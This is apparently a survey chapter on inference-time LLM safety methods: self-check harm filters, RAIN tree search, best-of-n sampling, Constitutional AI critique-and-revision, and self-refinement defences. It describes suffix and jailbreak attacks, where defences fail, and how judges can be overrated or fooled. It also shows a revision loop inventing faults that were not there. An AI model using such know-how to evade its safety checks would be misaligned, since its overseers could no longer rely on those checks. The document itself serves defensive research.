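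Phute and colleagues also tested a narrow range of attacks. They tried to reproduce a well-known suffix attack, but the optimisation was unstable and never produced a working string. They write that the filter performed consistently across attacks, but they don't report results for each type. They used largely different techniques on the two models, so readers can't separate the effect of the attack from that of the model in the table. They didn't design any attack to fool both the response generator and the filter. Other groups later ran their own tests of the filter.

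### Turning the answers into verdicts

Llama 2 didn't always answer in the required form, even when told to explicitly, so the researchers sorted the answers into "yes" and "no" by hand. A working service has to sort them automatically and needs a rule for answers that are neither.

Some answers may be missing from the results, because a false positive rate of 0.09 on 50 harmless responses would mean 4.5 false alarms. The accuracy figures don't fit either. If Llama 2 had caught all 50 harmful responses from GPT-3.5 and wrongly flagged 38% of 50 harmless ones, its accuracy would be 81.0%, not the reported 81.8%. For Llama 2's own text, the figures would fit if it had caught 49 of 50 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 4 of 43 harmless ones.

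If that is what happened, seven harmless responses have no verdict, perhaps because the filter's answers were unclear. A service would have a false positive rate of 4 in 50 (8%) if it delivered drafts with unclear verdicts, and 11 in 50 (22%) if it blocked them. Delivering them would also give attackers a reason to look for drafts that confuse the filter.

Phute and colleagues propose logit biasing, which adds a large number to the raw scores (logits) of "Yes" and "No" so that the model almost certainly chooses one of them. Software could then read the verdict without human help, and the researchers could test the filter on many more responses.

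A harm filter could also use the self-diagnosis formula of Schick and colleagues instead of a written answer, and flag a draft when the result exceeds a threshold that the developer chooses. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags every draft for which "Yes" is more likely than "No". A developer whose filter blocks too many harmless drafts could raise the threshold to 0.9, at the risk of missing more harmful ones. A written answer doesn't allow this adjustment, and a written "Yes" doesn't show whether the model rated the draft 51% or 99% likely to be harmful.

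Phute and colleagues also consider having the model summarise a draft before judging it, which they hope would make harmful and harmless drafts easier to tell apart. They haven't tested this, and it would add another call to the model.

### Use in practice

On their code page, Phute and colleagues say that the payroll company ADP has deployed the method, but they don't say which model ADP uses or what text it checks. Most questions to a payroll company are presumably harmless ones about wages and tax, so false alarms would matter at least as much as missed attacks. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms on 50 of its own harmless responses, but with a sample that small, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

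## How does a model rewind a half-written answer?

A self-examination filter can stop a harmful draft, but it doesn't provide a replacement. RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive INference) intervenes while the model is still writing and searches for a harmless way to continue. "Auto-regressive" means writing one token at a time. Li and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in May 2024.

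RAIN relies on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later training mainly teaches it which kinds of text to produce. If this is right, a base model can already write harmless answers, and a good enough search should find them without changing the model's weights.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a model was asked whether all mammals are vertebrates. In ordinary generation, it began with "No" and then claimed that the platypus and the echidna have no backbone. With RAIN, which lets the model go back, it began with "Yes" and explained why. The first answer is the kind of error that Zhang, Press and colleagues described, in which a wrong opening word leads to an invented justification.

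### The tree and the two loops

RAIN keeps several possible continuations in a tree instead of committing to each token immediately. The root is the text that can no longer change, which at first is only the user's prompt. Each branch adds a short run of tokens, and further branches can grow from its end. A branch with nothing growing from it yet is a leaf.

The search runs in an inner loop. Each round has five steps.

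1. Select: starting at the root, the software moves to the most promising continuation, then to the most promising continuation of that one, until it reaches a leaf.
2. Self-evaluate: the model reads the text from the root to the leaf and judges whether it is harmful. This produces a score.
3. Update: the software uses the score to revise the value of every continuation on the path, and of similar continuations beside the path.
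4. Extend: the software has the model write several possible continuations of the leaf and adds them to the tree.
5. Rewind: the software returns to the root and starts the next round.

When the inner loop ends, an outer loop permanently adds the root's most-visited continuation to the answer. The longer text becomes the root of a new search. This repeats until the model produces the token that marks the end of the answer.

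Li and colleagues illustrate the search with the prompt "How to rob?". The first two candidate openings are "To rob" and "For robbing". The search tries "To rob", which leads to "a bank" and "a shop". This scores badly, so the values of both openings fall. The software then samples a new candidate, "Robbing is", which can continue with "illegal". This scores well, so "Robbing is" becomes the start of the answer.

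The outer loop chooses a continuation by its number of visits because a single lucky score can give a continuation a high value, while a high visit count means it kept looking promising over many rounds. In the paper's description, the visit counts serve as probabilities for choosing the next piece of text, but the pseudo-code always takes the most-visited continuation.

### When the search stops

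The inner loop of the search runs for a configurable minimum number of rounds, then stops as soon as the most-visited continuation of the root has a value at or above a configurable threshold. If this never happens, the loop stops at a configurable maximum number of rounds.

If the search ends before any continuation meets the threshold, RAIN still adds the most-visited one to the answer, however low its value. The threshold controls how long the search runs but doesn't stop harmful text from reaching the user. A developer who wanted that guarantee would have to filter RAIN's output.

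RAIN also can't rewind past the root of its search. If the outer loop fixes a piece of text that looks harmless but leads to harmful text two sentences later, the model still has to continue from it. The search reduces this risk by exploring several continuations ahead before the first is fixed.

A search can also get stuck if all the candidates are bad in the same way. Twenty versions of "To rob a bank" would give the model nothing better to choose. The software therefore measures how much the candidates differ in meaning. If they are nearly alike and all have low values, it samples another one, as it did with "Robbing is".

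### The question the model answers

To judge a partial answer, the model reads the instruction "Determine if the assistant's response is harmful," followed by a second instruction to evaluate the conversation solely on its content. It then reads the text and two options, (A) for a harmless response and (B) for a harmful one.

Language models often favour one letter in a multiple-choice question whatever the options say. Li and colleagues therefore use two versions of the question, with the labels swapped, and average the results. If a model chooses A 70% of the time regardless of the text, it appears 70% sure that the text is harmless when A means "harmless", and 30% sure when B does. The average is 50%, which is correct because the model's choice doesn't depend on the text.

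The model judges the new text together with the user's request, whereas the filter of Phute and colleagues leaves the request out. Including the request helps the model judge short fragments, but also exposes it to any jailbreak in the request. An attacker can't alter the instruction itself, because the software adds it.

RAIN's evaluation prompt puts the instruction before the text and the options after it. Phute and colleagues found that Llama 2 raised far fewer false alarms when the whole question came last, so a different order might improve RAIN's evaluations too. For a separate test of truthfulness, Li and colleagues put the task before the answer and the question "Is the answer truthful?" after it, but they don't compare the two layouts.

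### Choosing what to explore

The software could always follow the continuation with the best score so far, but one early misjudgement might then keep it away from the best answer. RAIN's selection rule gives a bonus to continuations that the search has neglected. At each point in the tree, the software chooses the continuation with the highest

v + c · u

where v is the continuation's value, meaning the average score of the texts that begin with it. The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets, and Li and colleagues used c = 2 throughout. The exploration bonus u is

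u = p · √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the continuation, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all the candidates at that point, including this one. The bonus is large when p is high but the search has rarely tried the continuation.

Suppose the model is writing the note to the flatmate and has two candidate openings. Scores run from −1 for harmful to 1 for harmless, and the search has visited each opening once, so N = 2.

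| Continuation | p | v | n | u | v + 2u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "You are a lazy" | 0.6 | −1 | 1 | 0.42 | −0.15 |
| B: "Could you wash" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.92 |

For A, u is 0.6 · √2 / 2, or about 0.42. A gets the larger bonus because the model was twice as likely to write A as B. But the bonus doesn't make up for A's poor score, so the software explores B.

The search can still return to A. If it visits B until B has eight visits in total, and B's value stays at 0.5, then N = 9. A's score is then −1 + 2 · 0.9 = 0.8 and B's is 0.5 + 2 · 0.1 = 0.7, so the search returns to A. If it finds more insults there, A's value stays low, its bonus shrinks, and the search goes back to B.

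### Learning from one evaluation about several continuations

After an evaluation, the software updates the value of every continuation on the path from the root to the leaf. If "You are a lazy" leads to "slob", the bad score lowers the opening's value too. If the same opening also leads to "…but lovable friend" and that scores well, its value rises again. Valuing an opening by what follows it matters because a fragment of three or four words often isn't harmful or harmless on its own.

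Each evaluation requires another call to the language model, so RAIN also uses the result to revise siblings, which are alternatives that start from the same point in the tree. A separate, much smaller model called Sentence-BERT turns each continuation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the similarity is above a fixed threshold, the sibling's value and visit count change as follows:

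new v = (v · n + γ · s_xy · s) / (n + γ · s_xy)

new n = n + γ · s_xy

In these equations, v and n are the sibling's old value and visit count, s is the score that the continuation on the path has just received, and s_xy is the similarity between the sibling and that continuation. The constant γ (gamma), which Li and colleagues set to 0.2, discounts the score because it was given to a different text.

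Suppose "You are a lazy" scores −1. A sibling, "You are such a", scored 1 on its only evaluation, since it contains no insult yet. With a similarity of 0.5, γ · s_xy is 0.1. The sibling's new value is (1 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1)) / (1 + 0.1) = 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.82. Its visit count rises from 1 to 1.1, so the bad score counts as a tenth of a visit. If the similarity were 0.9, the value would fall to 0.69. If the model had evaluated the sibling directly and given it −1, the value would have fallen to 0, the average of 1 and −1.

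The discount and the threshold both limit the damage from a misleading embedding. Two sentences can be similar in wording and topic when only one of them is harmful, and Sentence-BERT is not used to judge harm.

### Harmlessness

Li and colleagues tested RAIN on questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset that tend to draw harmful answers. GPT-4 graded the answers. The table gives the harmlessness rate for ordinary generation, for RAIN, and for a simpler method in which the model writes 500 complete answers and picks the one it rates best.

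| Model | One answer | RAIN | Best of 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 69.3% | 64.4% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 81.2% | 86.6% | 81.7% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 97.0% | 88.1% |

On LLaMA 30B, RAIN removed more than four fifths of the harmful answers. The two 7B models improved by about five percentage points each. All nine percentages fit a test of 202 questions. If so, RAIN's gain was 30 questions for the 30B model and only 10 or 11 for each 7B model, few enough that chance could explain much of the 7B models' improvement. On two even smaller models, GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, RAIN did about as well as ordinary generation.

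Size probably matters because RAIN is limited by the model's judgement, and LLaMA 7B was barely better than chance at judging its own answers. Results on another task support this explanation. Li and colleagues gave models the opening words of film reviews and changed the evaluation question to ask whether the review was positive. RAIN raised LLaMA 7B's share of positive reviews from 62.1% to 82.1%, a gain four times as large as its gain in harmlessness. A favourable review is presumably easier to recognise than a harmful answer. Two fine-tuned models of the same size, Alpaca and Vicuna, gained 22 and 25 points.

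A model can become harmless by refusing everything, so GPT-4 also graded how helpful the answers were. RAIN slightly reduced helpfulness in small models, and the loss was smaller in larger models. In one published example, a model with RAIN was asked for the best way to hack someone's computer. It advised against hacking and suggested that a user worried about someone's security contact that person directly. In another, it declined to answer a question about crashing a plane into a skyscraper.

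Ten people graded answers from LLaMA 2 13B without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 89.5% of the ordinary answers and 96.6% of RAIN's answers harmless, an improvement of 7.1 points. With GPT-4 as the grader, the figures were 91.1% and 98.3%, an improvement of 7.2 points. This similarity makes it unlikely that RAIN's gain on this model came from a bias in GPT-4's grading.

### Why 500 samples did worse

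Li and colleagues think that repeated sampling failed because there are too many possible texts to search at random. This explanation is doubtful for harmlessness, because the model answers 82% of questions harmlessly on its first attempt. Even if it answered a particular question harmlessly only 1% of the time, 500 samples would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one harmless answer. In most of the failures, the model probably had a harmless answer among its samples and chose a harmful one.

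Research on this method, generally called best-of-n sampling, suggests why. A judge scores n complete answers, and the software delivers the one with the highest score. The judge is usually a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) explain that raising n leads to the selection of higher-scoring answers, whether or not the scores are right. With an imperfect judge, more samples mean more chances to find an answer that the judge overrates. They observed diminishing returns, and in some cases worse answers, as n grew.

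RAIN and best-of-n sampling use the same imperfect judge, but a single mistake affects RAIN less. Best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest of 500 scores, so one wrong score can decide the result. RAIN averages the scores of many texts that share an opening, and one wrong score changes that average only a little. This may explain how RAIN beat 500 samples in a small fraction of the time, though Li and colleagues didn't test this separately, which they could have done by having the model evaluate each of the 500 answers several times.

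### Suffix attacks

Phute and colleagues couldn't get the well-known suffix attack to work, but Li and colleagues did, and they ran it against Vicuna, a family of chat models fine-tuned from LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT. In the white-box version, the attack used the model's internal calculations to find a separate suffix for each harmful request on each model. In the transferred version, it used Vicuna 7B and 13B to find a single suffix, which the researchers then applied to all three models. The table gives attack success rates.

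| Attack | Model | Ordinary generation | RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Vicuna 7B | 86% | 72% |
| White-box | Vicuna 13B | 83% | 38% |
| White-box | Vicuna 33B | 94% | 19% |
| Transferred | Vicuna 7B | 80% | 55% |
| Transferred | Vicuna 13B | 79% | 32% |
| Transferred | Vicuna 33B | 34% | 10% |

Again, the benefit grew with model size. RAIN blocked about a sixth of the successful white-box attacks on the 7B model and four fifths of those on the 33B model. Only the last row of the transferred results shows a suffix working on a model that the attacker hadn't used to find it.

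In the published examples, RAIN's answers to these attacks begin "I'm sorry, but I cannot", a kind of refusal that a safety-trained chat model can already produce. If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues found, going back to the beginning helps by giving the model more chances to start with a refusal.

Li and colleagues say they do not claim robustness to adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular defence in mind. In their test, the attacker optimised each suffix against ordinary generation, without RAIN. An attacker who knew about RAIN could also try to mislead its evaluation, perhaps through text in the request, which the model reads when it judges the answer. The 19% was measured against one fixed attack, and a determined attacker could well do better.

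### Which parts of RAIN matter?

To find out what each refinement contributed, Li and colleagues removed three of them one after another and repeated the white-box attack on the chat version of LLaMA 2 13B.

| Version of RAIN | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 19% |
| Without the similarity update | 22% |
| Also without extra candidates when the search is stuck | 25% |
| Also without the exploration bonus (c = 0) | 27% |

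Each removal raised the attack's success rate by two or three points. The comparison doesn't include ordinary generation on the same model, so it doesn't show how much of the protection remained at 27%. It also doesn't show whether the tree is needed. Testing a version that wrote a sentence, judged it and tried again if it was harmful would have been useful, because that version would be much easier to build.

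### Comparison with training

Developers commonly make models safer with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model provides the judgements instead. RAIN also uses a language model to judge model-written text, but it applies those judgements while producing each answer, whereas RLAIF uses them to change the weights during training.

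Li and colleagues trained versions of LLaMA 30B with both methods, compared their harmlessness rates with RAIN's, and described RAIN as comparable, if not better. A developer with more data and experience might have got better results from either method, so the comparison mainly shows that RAIN can compete with a modest training effort.

RAIN's practical advantage is that it needs no training data and little more memory than ordinary generation. By comparison, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, needed 33,000 prompts with human rankings for its reward model alone, and RLHF involves up to four large models at once. But every answer takes about four times as long with RAIN, whereas a trained model runs at normal speed. Li and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by having RAIN write good answers and then fine-tuning a model on them, so that the search is needed only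 to create the training data.

RAIN can also be applied to a model that has already been through RLHF. Li and colleagues tested it with the chat version of LLaMA 2 13B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When the model used RAIN to check its answers for truthfulness, its share of truthful answers rose from 69.2% to 74.1%. The share of informative answers fell only from 98.8% to 98.6%, so the model didn't become more truthful by avoiding the questions.

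### Is searching better than sampling?

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) groups RAIN with DeAL, a 2024 method that also treats writing as a search but can use many kinds of judge. In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested DeAL and another search method against best-of-n sampling. They didn't test RAIN, but their results are relevant to RAIN's central idea that judging unfinished text is worth the effort.

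Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small separate classifier, scored them. The attack forced each answer to begin with harmful text. DeAL used a tree search broadly similar to RAIN's. The other method, Rebase, used beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial answers at each step. All the methods had the same computing budget. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

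| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| DeAL (tree search) | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Rebase (beam search) | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-n sampling | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Both search methods did worse than best-of-n sampling, which writes several answers and keeps the safest. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the computation that scoring requires. Best-of-n sampling needs one score per complete answer, but a search needs several at every step, which uses computation that could have produced more answers. When beam search considered four continuations at each step instead of two, attack success fell from 78% to 56%, but the search used more than two and a half times as much computation.

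SAFFRON-1 reduces the computation this search needs by using a classifier that scores every possible next token in a single call. The classifier was trained on 4 million scores for partial texts. Even with a search 64 candidates wide, about a third of the attacks on the HEx-PHI benchmark succeeded.

These results seem to contradict the finding that RAIN beats 500 samples. The judge may be part of the explanation. Llama Guard is trained to recognise unsafe text, so taking the highest of many scores is less risky than it is with a base model judging itself. The test also favoured sampling, because answers were at most 32 tokens long and a complete new attempt took little compute. In a long answer, going back one sentence saves much more work than starting again. But RAIN uses the full language model as its judge, so each evaluation takes more compute than a call to a small classifier. RAIN's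 advantage over sampling may therefore not hold when a good, small classifier is available.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed too. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) found that most search-based methods failed to improve the reward on mathematical problems, and that accuracy could fall below what the model achieved without search. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 methods, including RAIN, and retested eight representative ones on four models. Those that act on the output generally brought modest gains in safety and truthfulness, with little harm to the models' other abilities.

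More computation can also help without a tree. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured how often attacks succeeded as models used more computation to answer. When the attacker's effort was fixed, the success rate generally fell towards zero. In some cases, though, an attack failed when the model used very little computation, succeeded more often as the amount grew, and failed again only when it became large.

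### Other ways to rewind

Faria and Smith's own method, QAlign, rewinds without building a tree. It starts with a complete answer, picks a random position in it, keeps everything before that position and has the model rewrite the rest. A reward model scores both versions. The software then accepts the new version with probability

min(1, exp((r_new − r_old) / β) · L_old / L_new)

where r_new and r_old are the two scores and L_new and L_old are the lengths of the two answers. The constant β sets how strongly the scores influence the choice. If the answers are equally long, the software always accepts a version with a higher score. With β = 1, it accepts a version that scores one point lower with probability e^(−1), or about 37%.

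Accepting some lower scores keeps QAlign from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. After many rounds, it returns the most common result for a maths problem, or the answer that most resembles the others for an open question, rather than the answer with the highest score. Faria and Smith found that its accuracy kept improving with more computation where best-of-n sampling got worse. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 35% higher than with a single answer. Their tests covered mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. They didn't include harmful requests, but the procedure would work with any judge that can score an answer.

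A more recent method, *REWIND* (2026), uses rewinding to repair faulty reasoning. It uses the model's uncertainty to decide where to revise, and aligns the revision with a natural boundary in the text, such as a full stop or a new line. Restricting the boundaries to full stops and new lines preserved most of the method's performance on mathematics and programming tests. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters beat a single attempt by one with 72 billion on four of five benchmarks, though the larger model did better on GSM8K.

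Such boundaries could suit RAIN, since a complete sentence is easier to judge than a fragment. Uncertainty is a less promising trigger for catching harm. A model that has accepted a jailbreak may write the next dangerous sentence confidently, so the software would still need to check whether the text is harmful.

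## Can a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful draft?

Unlike RAIN, which steps in while the model is still writing, the critique-and-revision loop starts from a finished draft. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known form of this loop. Researchers at Anthropic developed it to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers.

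### The loop in Constitutional AI

The critique-and-revision loop starts with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF on ratings of helpfulness alone, so it tended to comply with any request, including harmful ones. Instead of collecting thousands of harm ratings, Bai and colleagues wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. Each principle contains one instruction to criticise a draft and another to revise it.

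1. The model reads the user's prompt and writes a draft.
2. The software picks a principle at random and adds its critique instruction to the context. The model writes a critique.
3. The software adds the principle's revision instruction, and the model rewrites the draft.
4. The software joins the new version to the original prompt, leaves out the critique, and returns to the second step.

In the paper's example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the draft recommends an app whose name the researchers made up. An instruction then prompts the model to identify specific ways in which the response is harmful, unethical or illegal. The resulting critique is that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. After a further instruction to remove all such content, the model writes a new answer that advises against the idea and warns of legal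 trouble.

The model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision. Bai and colleagues fixed this by adding a few worked examples of both to the context.

The model in this loop reads the user's prompt, including any jailbreak in it, every time it criticises or revises its draft, unlike the filter of Phute and colleagues, which isn't given the prompt.

### What each revision changed

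Bai and colleagues ran the loop four times on prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They scored every version with reward models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness rose and helpfulness fell with each revision. A third reward model, trained on both kinds of preference, gave steadily higher scores, so by that measure the gain in harmlessness outweighed the loss in helpfulness.

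The fall in helpfulness is partly intended. A reward model trained only on what people find helpful will presumably score the answer with the wifi app higher than the one without it. The test used only provocative prompts, so it doesn't show how much the loop would worsen answers to ordinary questions.

The gains from later revisions are also less certain than the gain from the first. Bai and colleagues warn that their reward models are less reliable at high scores, which later revisions tend to receive. When they read samples themselves, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of further revisions was harder to see.

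Bai and colleagues also tested whether the model needs to write a critique, by asking it for a revision directly. Criticising the draft first made small models' revisions less harmful but made almost no difference for large models. They kept the critique step mainly because it gives people some view of the model's reasoning.

The number of principles in the constitution had no significant effect on harmlessness, but having more principles made the revisions more varied, which was useful for training.

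### Critiques that invent faults

The revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts, even though the critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. In a published example with four rounds, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the draft gives advice. The first critique objects, and the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks and assistance programmes.

The model continues to critique and revise its answer after nothing important remains to be fixed. In the second critique, it describes the answer as perfect, but it still rewrites it with a few words changed. The third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth is that discussing illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody has mentioned children. The final version drops the legal point and adds a line about acting ethically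 and respectfully towards others.

These later edits did little damage, but they responded to faults that didn't exist. The wording of the instruction probably contributes, because asking a model to identify the specific ways in which a response is harmful assumes that it is harmful. A model that follows instructions well will therefore tend to find a fault.

### From training data to live answers

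Anthropic used the critique-and-revision loop to produce training data, not to revise answers to users. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 provocative prompts, most of them written by a model, and generated four revisions for each. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers. Crowdworkers found this model more harmless than one trained only to be helpful, but less harmless than one trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Further training with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) produced the most harmless assistants in the paper. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated the approach on a much smaller scale with Llama 3 8B and about 10,000 training conversations.

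Other developers ran the loop live. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, offered it as a ready-made component, and its *constitutional_ai* reference page credits the method to Bai and colleagues. A developer supplies the principles, and the component returns the first response, the critiques and revisions, and the final response. In one LangChain example, the critique instruction is "Tell if this answer is good" and the revision instruction is "Give a better answer", so a developer can use the loop for style or accuracy as easily as for harm.

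LangChain's guide *Constitutional chain* says that the ConstitutionalChain component ensures that a model's output follows a set of principles. This is an overstatement, because the model that wrote the draft also writes the revision and can fail again. LangChain's *ConstitutionalChain* reference page now marks the component as deprecated, which means that developers should no longer build on it.

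Bad revisions also matter more when a model runs the loop live than when the loop produces training data. A few make little difference among more than 700,000 training examples, but in live use each one goes to a user as the answer to their question. Each round also makes the user wait while the model writes a critique and a revision.

### The model's own score against an outside score

A critique is only useful if it is right about the draft. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) compared critiques based on an outside tool with critiques based on the model's own judgement. Their method has a model check its output with a tool suited to the task, such as a search engine for facts, and then correct the output. For toxicity, they used Perspective API, the scorer that Schick and colleagues had used.

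The researchers took 1,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and had two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, continue each one 25 times. Perspective API scored each continuation for overall toxicity and for specific kinds of toxicity, such as insult. The software turned the highest of the specific scores into a short critique, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult", and the model rewrote the text. This was repeated until overall toxicity fell below 10%, for at most four rounds. In the comparison version, the language model supplied the scores instead of Perspective API.

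In the results table, maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. The next column gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 50%. Perplexity is lower for more fluent text.

| Model and feedback | Maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no correction | 0.344 | 21.0% | 13.97 |
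| With Perspective API's scores | 0.180 | 4.5% | 14.43 |
| With the model's own scores | 0.353 | 22.7% | 15.16 |
| ChatGPT, no correction | 0.325 | 19.2% | 14.54 |
| With Perspective API's scores | 0.173 | 4.0% | 15.66 |
| With the model's own scores | 0.339 | 22.3% | 17.33 |

The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell by almost four fifths for both models when they used outside scores. When they used their own scores instead, both did slightly worse than with no correction, and their text became less fluent. Gou and colleagues conclude that a language model has difficulty reducing toxicity on its own. They found similar weaknesses when models corrected their own facts and reasoning.

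The comparison favours the outside tool, because Perspective API both guided the rewriting and graded the result. A model that can see the grader's scores can keep editing until the text scores well, even when the scores are wrong. A different grader, or human raters, might have found a smaller gap. But this advantage can't explain why the models' own scores brought no improvement. If those scores had identified toxic text reasonably well, Perspective API should have measured at least some improvement.

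### A more favourable result for self-correction

Krishna (2023), in *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models*, found that a model could reduce the toxicity of its own output without outside help. He tested a version of GPT-3.5 on the prompts labelled "challenging" in RealToxicityPrompts. The first instruction already asked for a non-toxic continuation. Krishna then asked the model seven times to evaluate the toxicity of its sentence and write a less toxic one. He graded the results with Perspective API but never showed the model the grades.

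He ran the test at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At the lower temperature, average toxicity fell from 0.31 to 0.18 after one correction. At the higher one, it fell from 0.27 to 0.17. Most of the decline came in the early rounds.

The average includes some texts that got worse. After the first correction, about 70% of the texts were less toxic than before and about 10% were more toxic. The share that got worse grew in later rounds but stayed below the share that improved. Krishna calls this "self-doubt", because a model that has already produced an acceptable answer may abandon it when asked to review it.

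One text still scored above 0.7 after seven rounds. The model had correctly identified a swear word as the cause but couldn't remove it, because the word was in the prompt and the instructions required the prompt to stay in the sentence.

Krishna's results and those of Gou and colleagues are easier to reconcile than they look, because Krishna averaged toxicity scores over all texts, while Gou and colleagues used the worst score of 25. Suppose four continuations score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 before rewriting, and 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.7 after. The average falls from 0.30 to about 0.23, but the worst score rises. If one rewrite in ten makes a text more toxic, the worst score of 25 can easily stay as high as it was.

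The instructions also differed. Krishna always told the model to write something less toxic. In the other experiment, the model first had to score its text for toxicity, and a low score presumably ended the process. A model that underestimated its text's toxicity would still have tried to improve it in Krishna's test. The prompts were different too, and harder prompts leave more room for improvement.

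### More rounds add little

Later work supports Krishna's conclusion that the first correction matters most. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measured toxicity in several open models after each round of self-correction without outside feedback. In Qwen2.5-7B, toxicity fell from 0.57 to 0.19 in the first round and only to 0.15 over the next three.

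The same paper also tested instructions to make harmless text more toxic. Under the stronger of two instructions, Qwen2.5-7B raised toxicity from 0.02 to 0.78 in one round. The ability to revise therefore doesn't depend on a preference for harmless text. The model follows the instruction in either direction, so the safety of the loop depends on what the instruction is and whether anything else in the context overrides it.

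For some tasks, further rounds of self-correction add nothing. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) ran up to ten rounds on several tasks and found that results generally improved and then levelled off. On jailbreak defence and social bias reduction, performance reached its best level after the first round and stayed there.

Newer models can leave very little toxic text after correcting themselves. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang and colleagues used self-correction as a baseline on 3,000 toxic prompts. Self-correction left 0.15% of the texts toxic with Llama 3.1 8B and 1.25% with the older Llama 3 8B. Their own method left none, so a model of the same size could fix the few cases that self-correction missed.

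### Rewriting under jailbreaks

Toxicity tests mostly measure rude or hateful language. In *Break the Breakout*, Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024) tested rewriting, which they call self-refinement, as a defence against jailbreaks. They used 619 jailbreak prompts of several kinds and collected 2,623 answers from each of three open models with about 7 billion parameters. Of these, Llama 2 chat had received extensive safety training, while Starling and Zephyr had been trained mainly to be helpful.

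In Kim and colleagues' version, a separate classifier called a cost model first checks whether a draft is harmful. Only harmful drafts enter the loop, in which the language model explains what is wrong with the draft and rewrites it. The language models Starling and Zephyr didn't always give proper feedback, because they could judge a harmful answer to be what the user had asked for. Kim and colleagues therefore made each critique begin with "The problem with this response is that".

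The table shows attack success rates after one round. SmoothLLM, the strongest of the other defences tested, runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote.

| Defence | Starling | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 79.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| Self-refinement | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Self-refinement with formatting | 0.5% | 1.8% |

After one round of rewriting, Starling and Zephyr both had lower attack success rates than the 11.9% for Llama 2 chat without any added defence. The rates kept falling until about the fourth round, then levelled off above zero in both models.

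When the method failed, the model usually critiqued its draft correctly but rewrote it badly. The jailbreak was still in the context, and the model followed it again instead of the critique. The formatting in the last row presents the prompt and draft as structured data, so that the model is more likely to treat them as text to edit than as instructions. After ten rounds, Zephyr's attack success rate was 1.4% without formatting and 0.1% with it.

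These results are little evidence of whether a model can recognise its own harmful drafts, because the cost model identified them. They also make the method look better than it is, because the same cost model graded the final answers. Any harmful answer that it mistook for a safe one left the loop and counted as a success for the defence. The cost model classified about 96% of answers correctly on a standard test set, and its error rate of about 4% is higher than some of the rates in the table. The very low figures are therefore better read as evidence of a large improvement than as exact measurements.

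Judged by a search for refusal phrases, 54.6% of the attacks on Starling still succeeded after rewriting, compared with 2.0% according to the cost model. Many of the new answers presumably avoided the harm without using a standard refusal phrase.

### When rewriting beats blocking

The main advantage of rewriting is that the user still gets an answer. This matters most when the request is reasonable and the harm is incidental, as in the note to the flatmate. Rewriting could also help the office manager who needs a sample phishing email for training, since a model given the request might keep the email and clearly mark it as an example.

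A rewritten answer to a harmful request can be more useful than a refusal notice. The revised answer about grocery theft mentions food banks, which may be what the user needs. Bai and colleagues wanted answers like this because their earlier assistant had learned to avoid sensitive subjects with stock phrases. They found that revised responses were rarely evasive.

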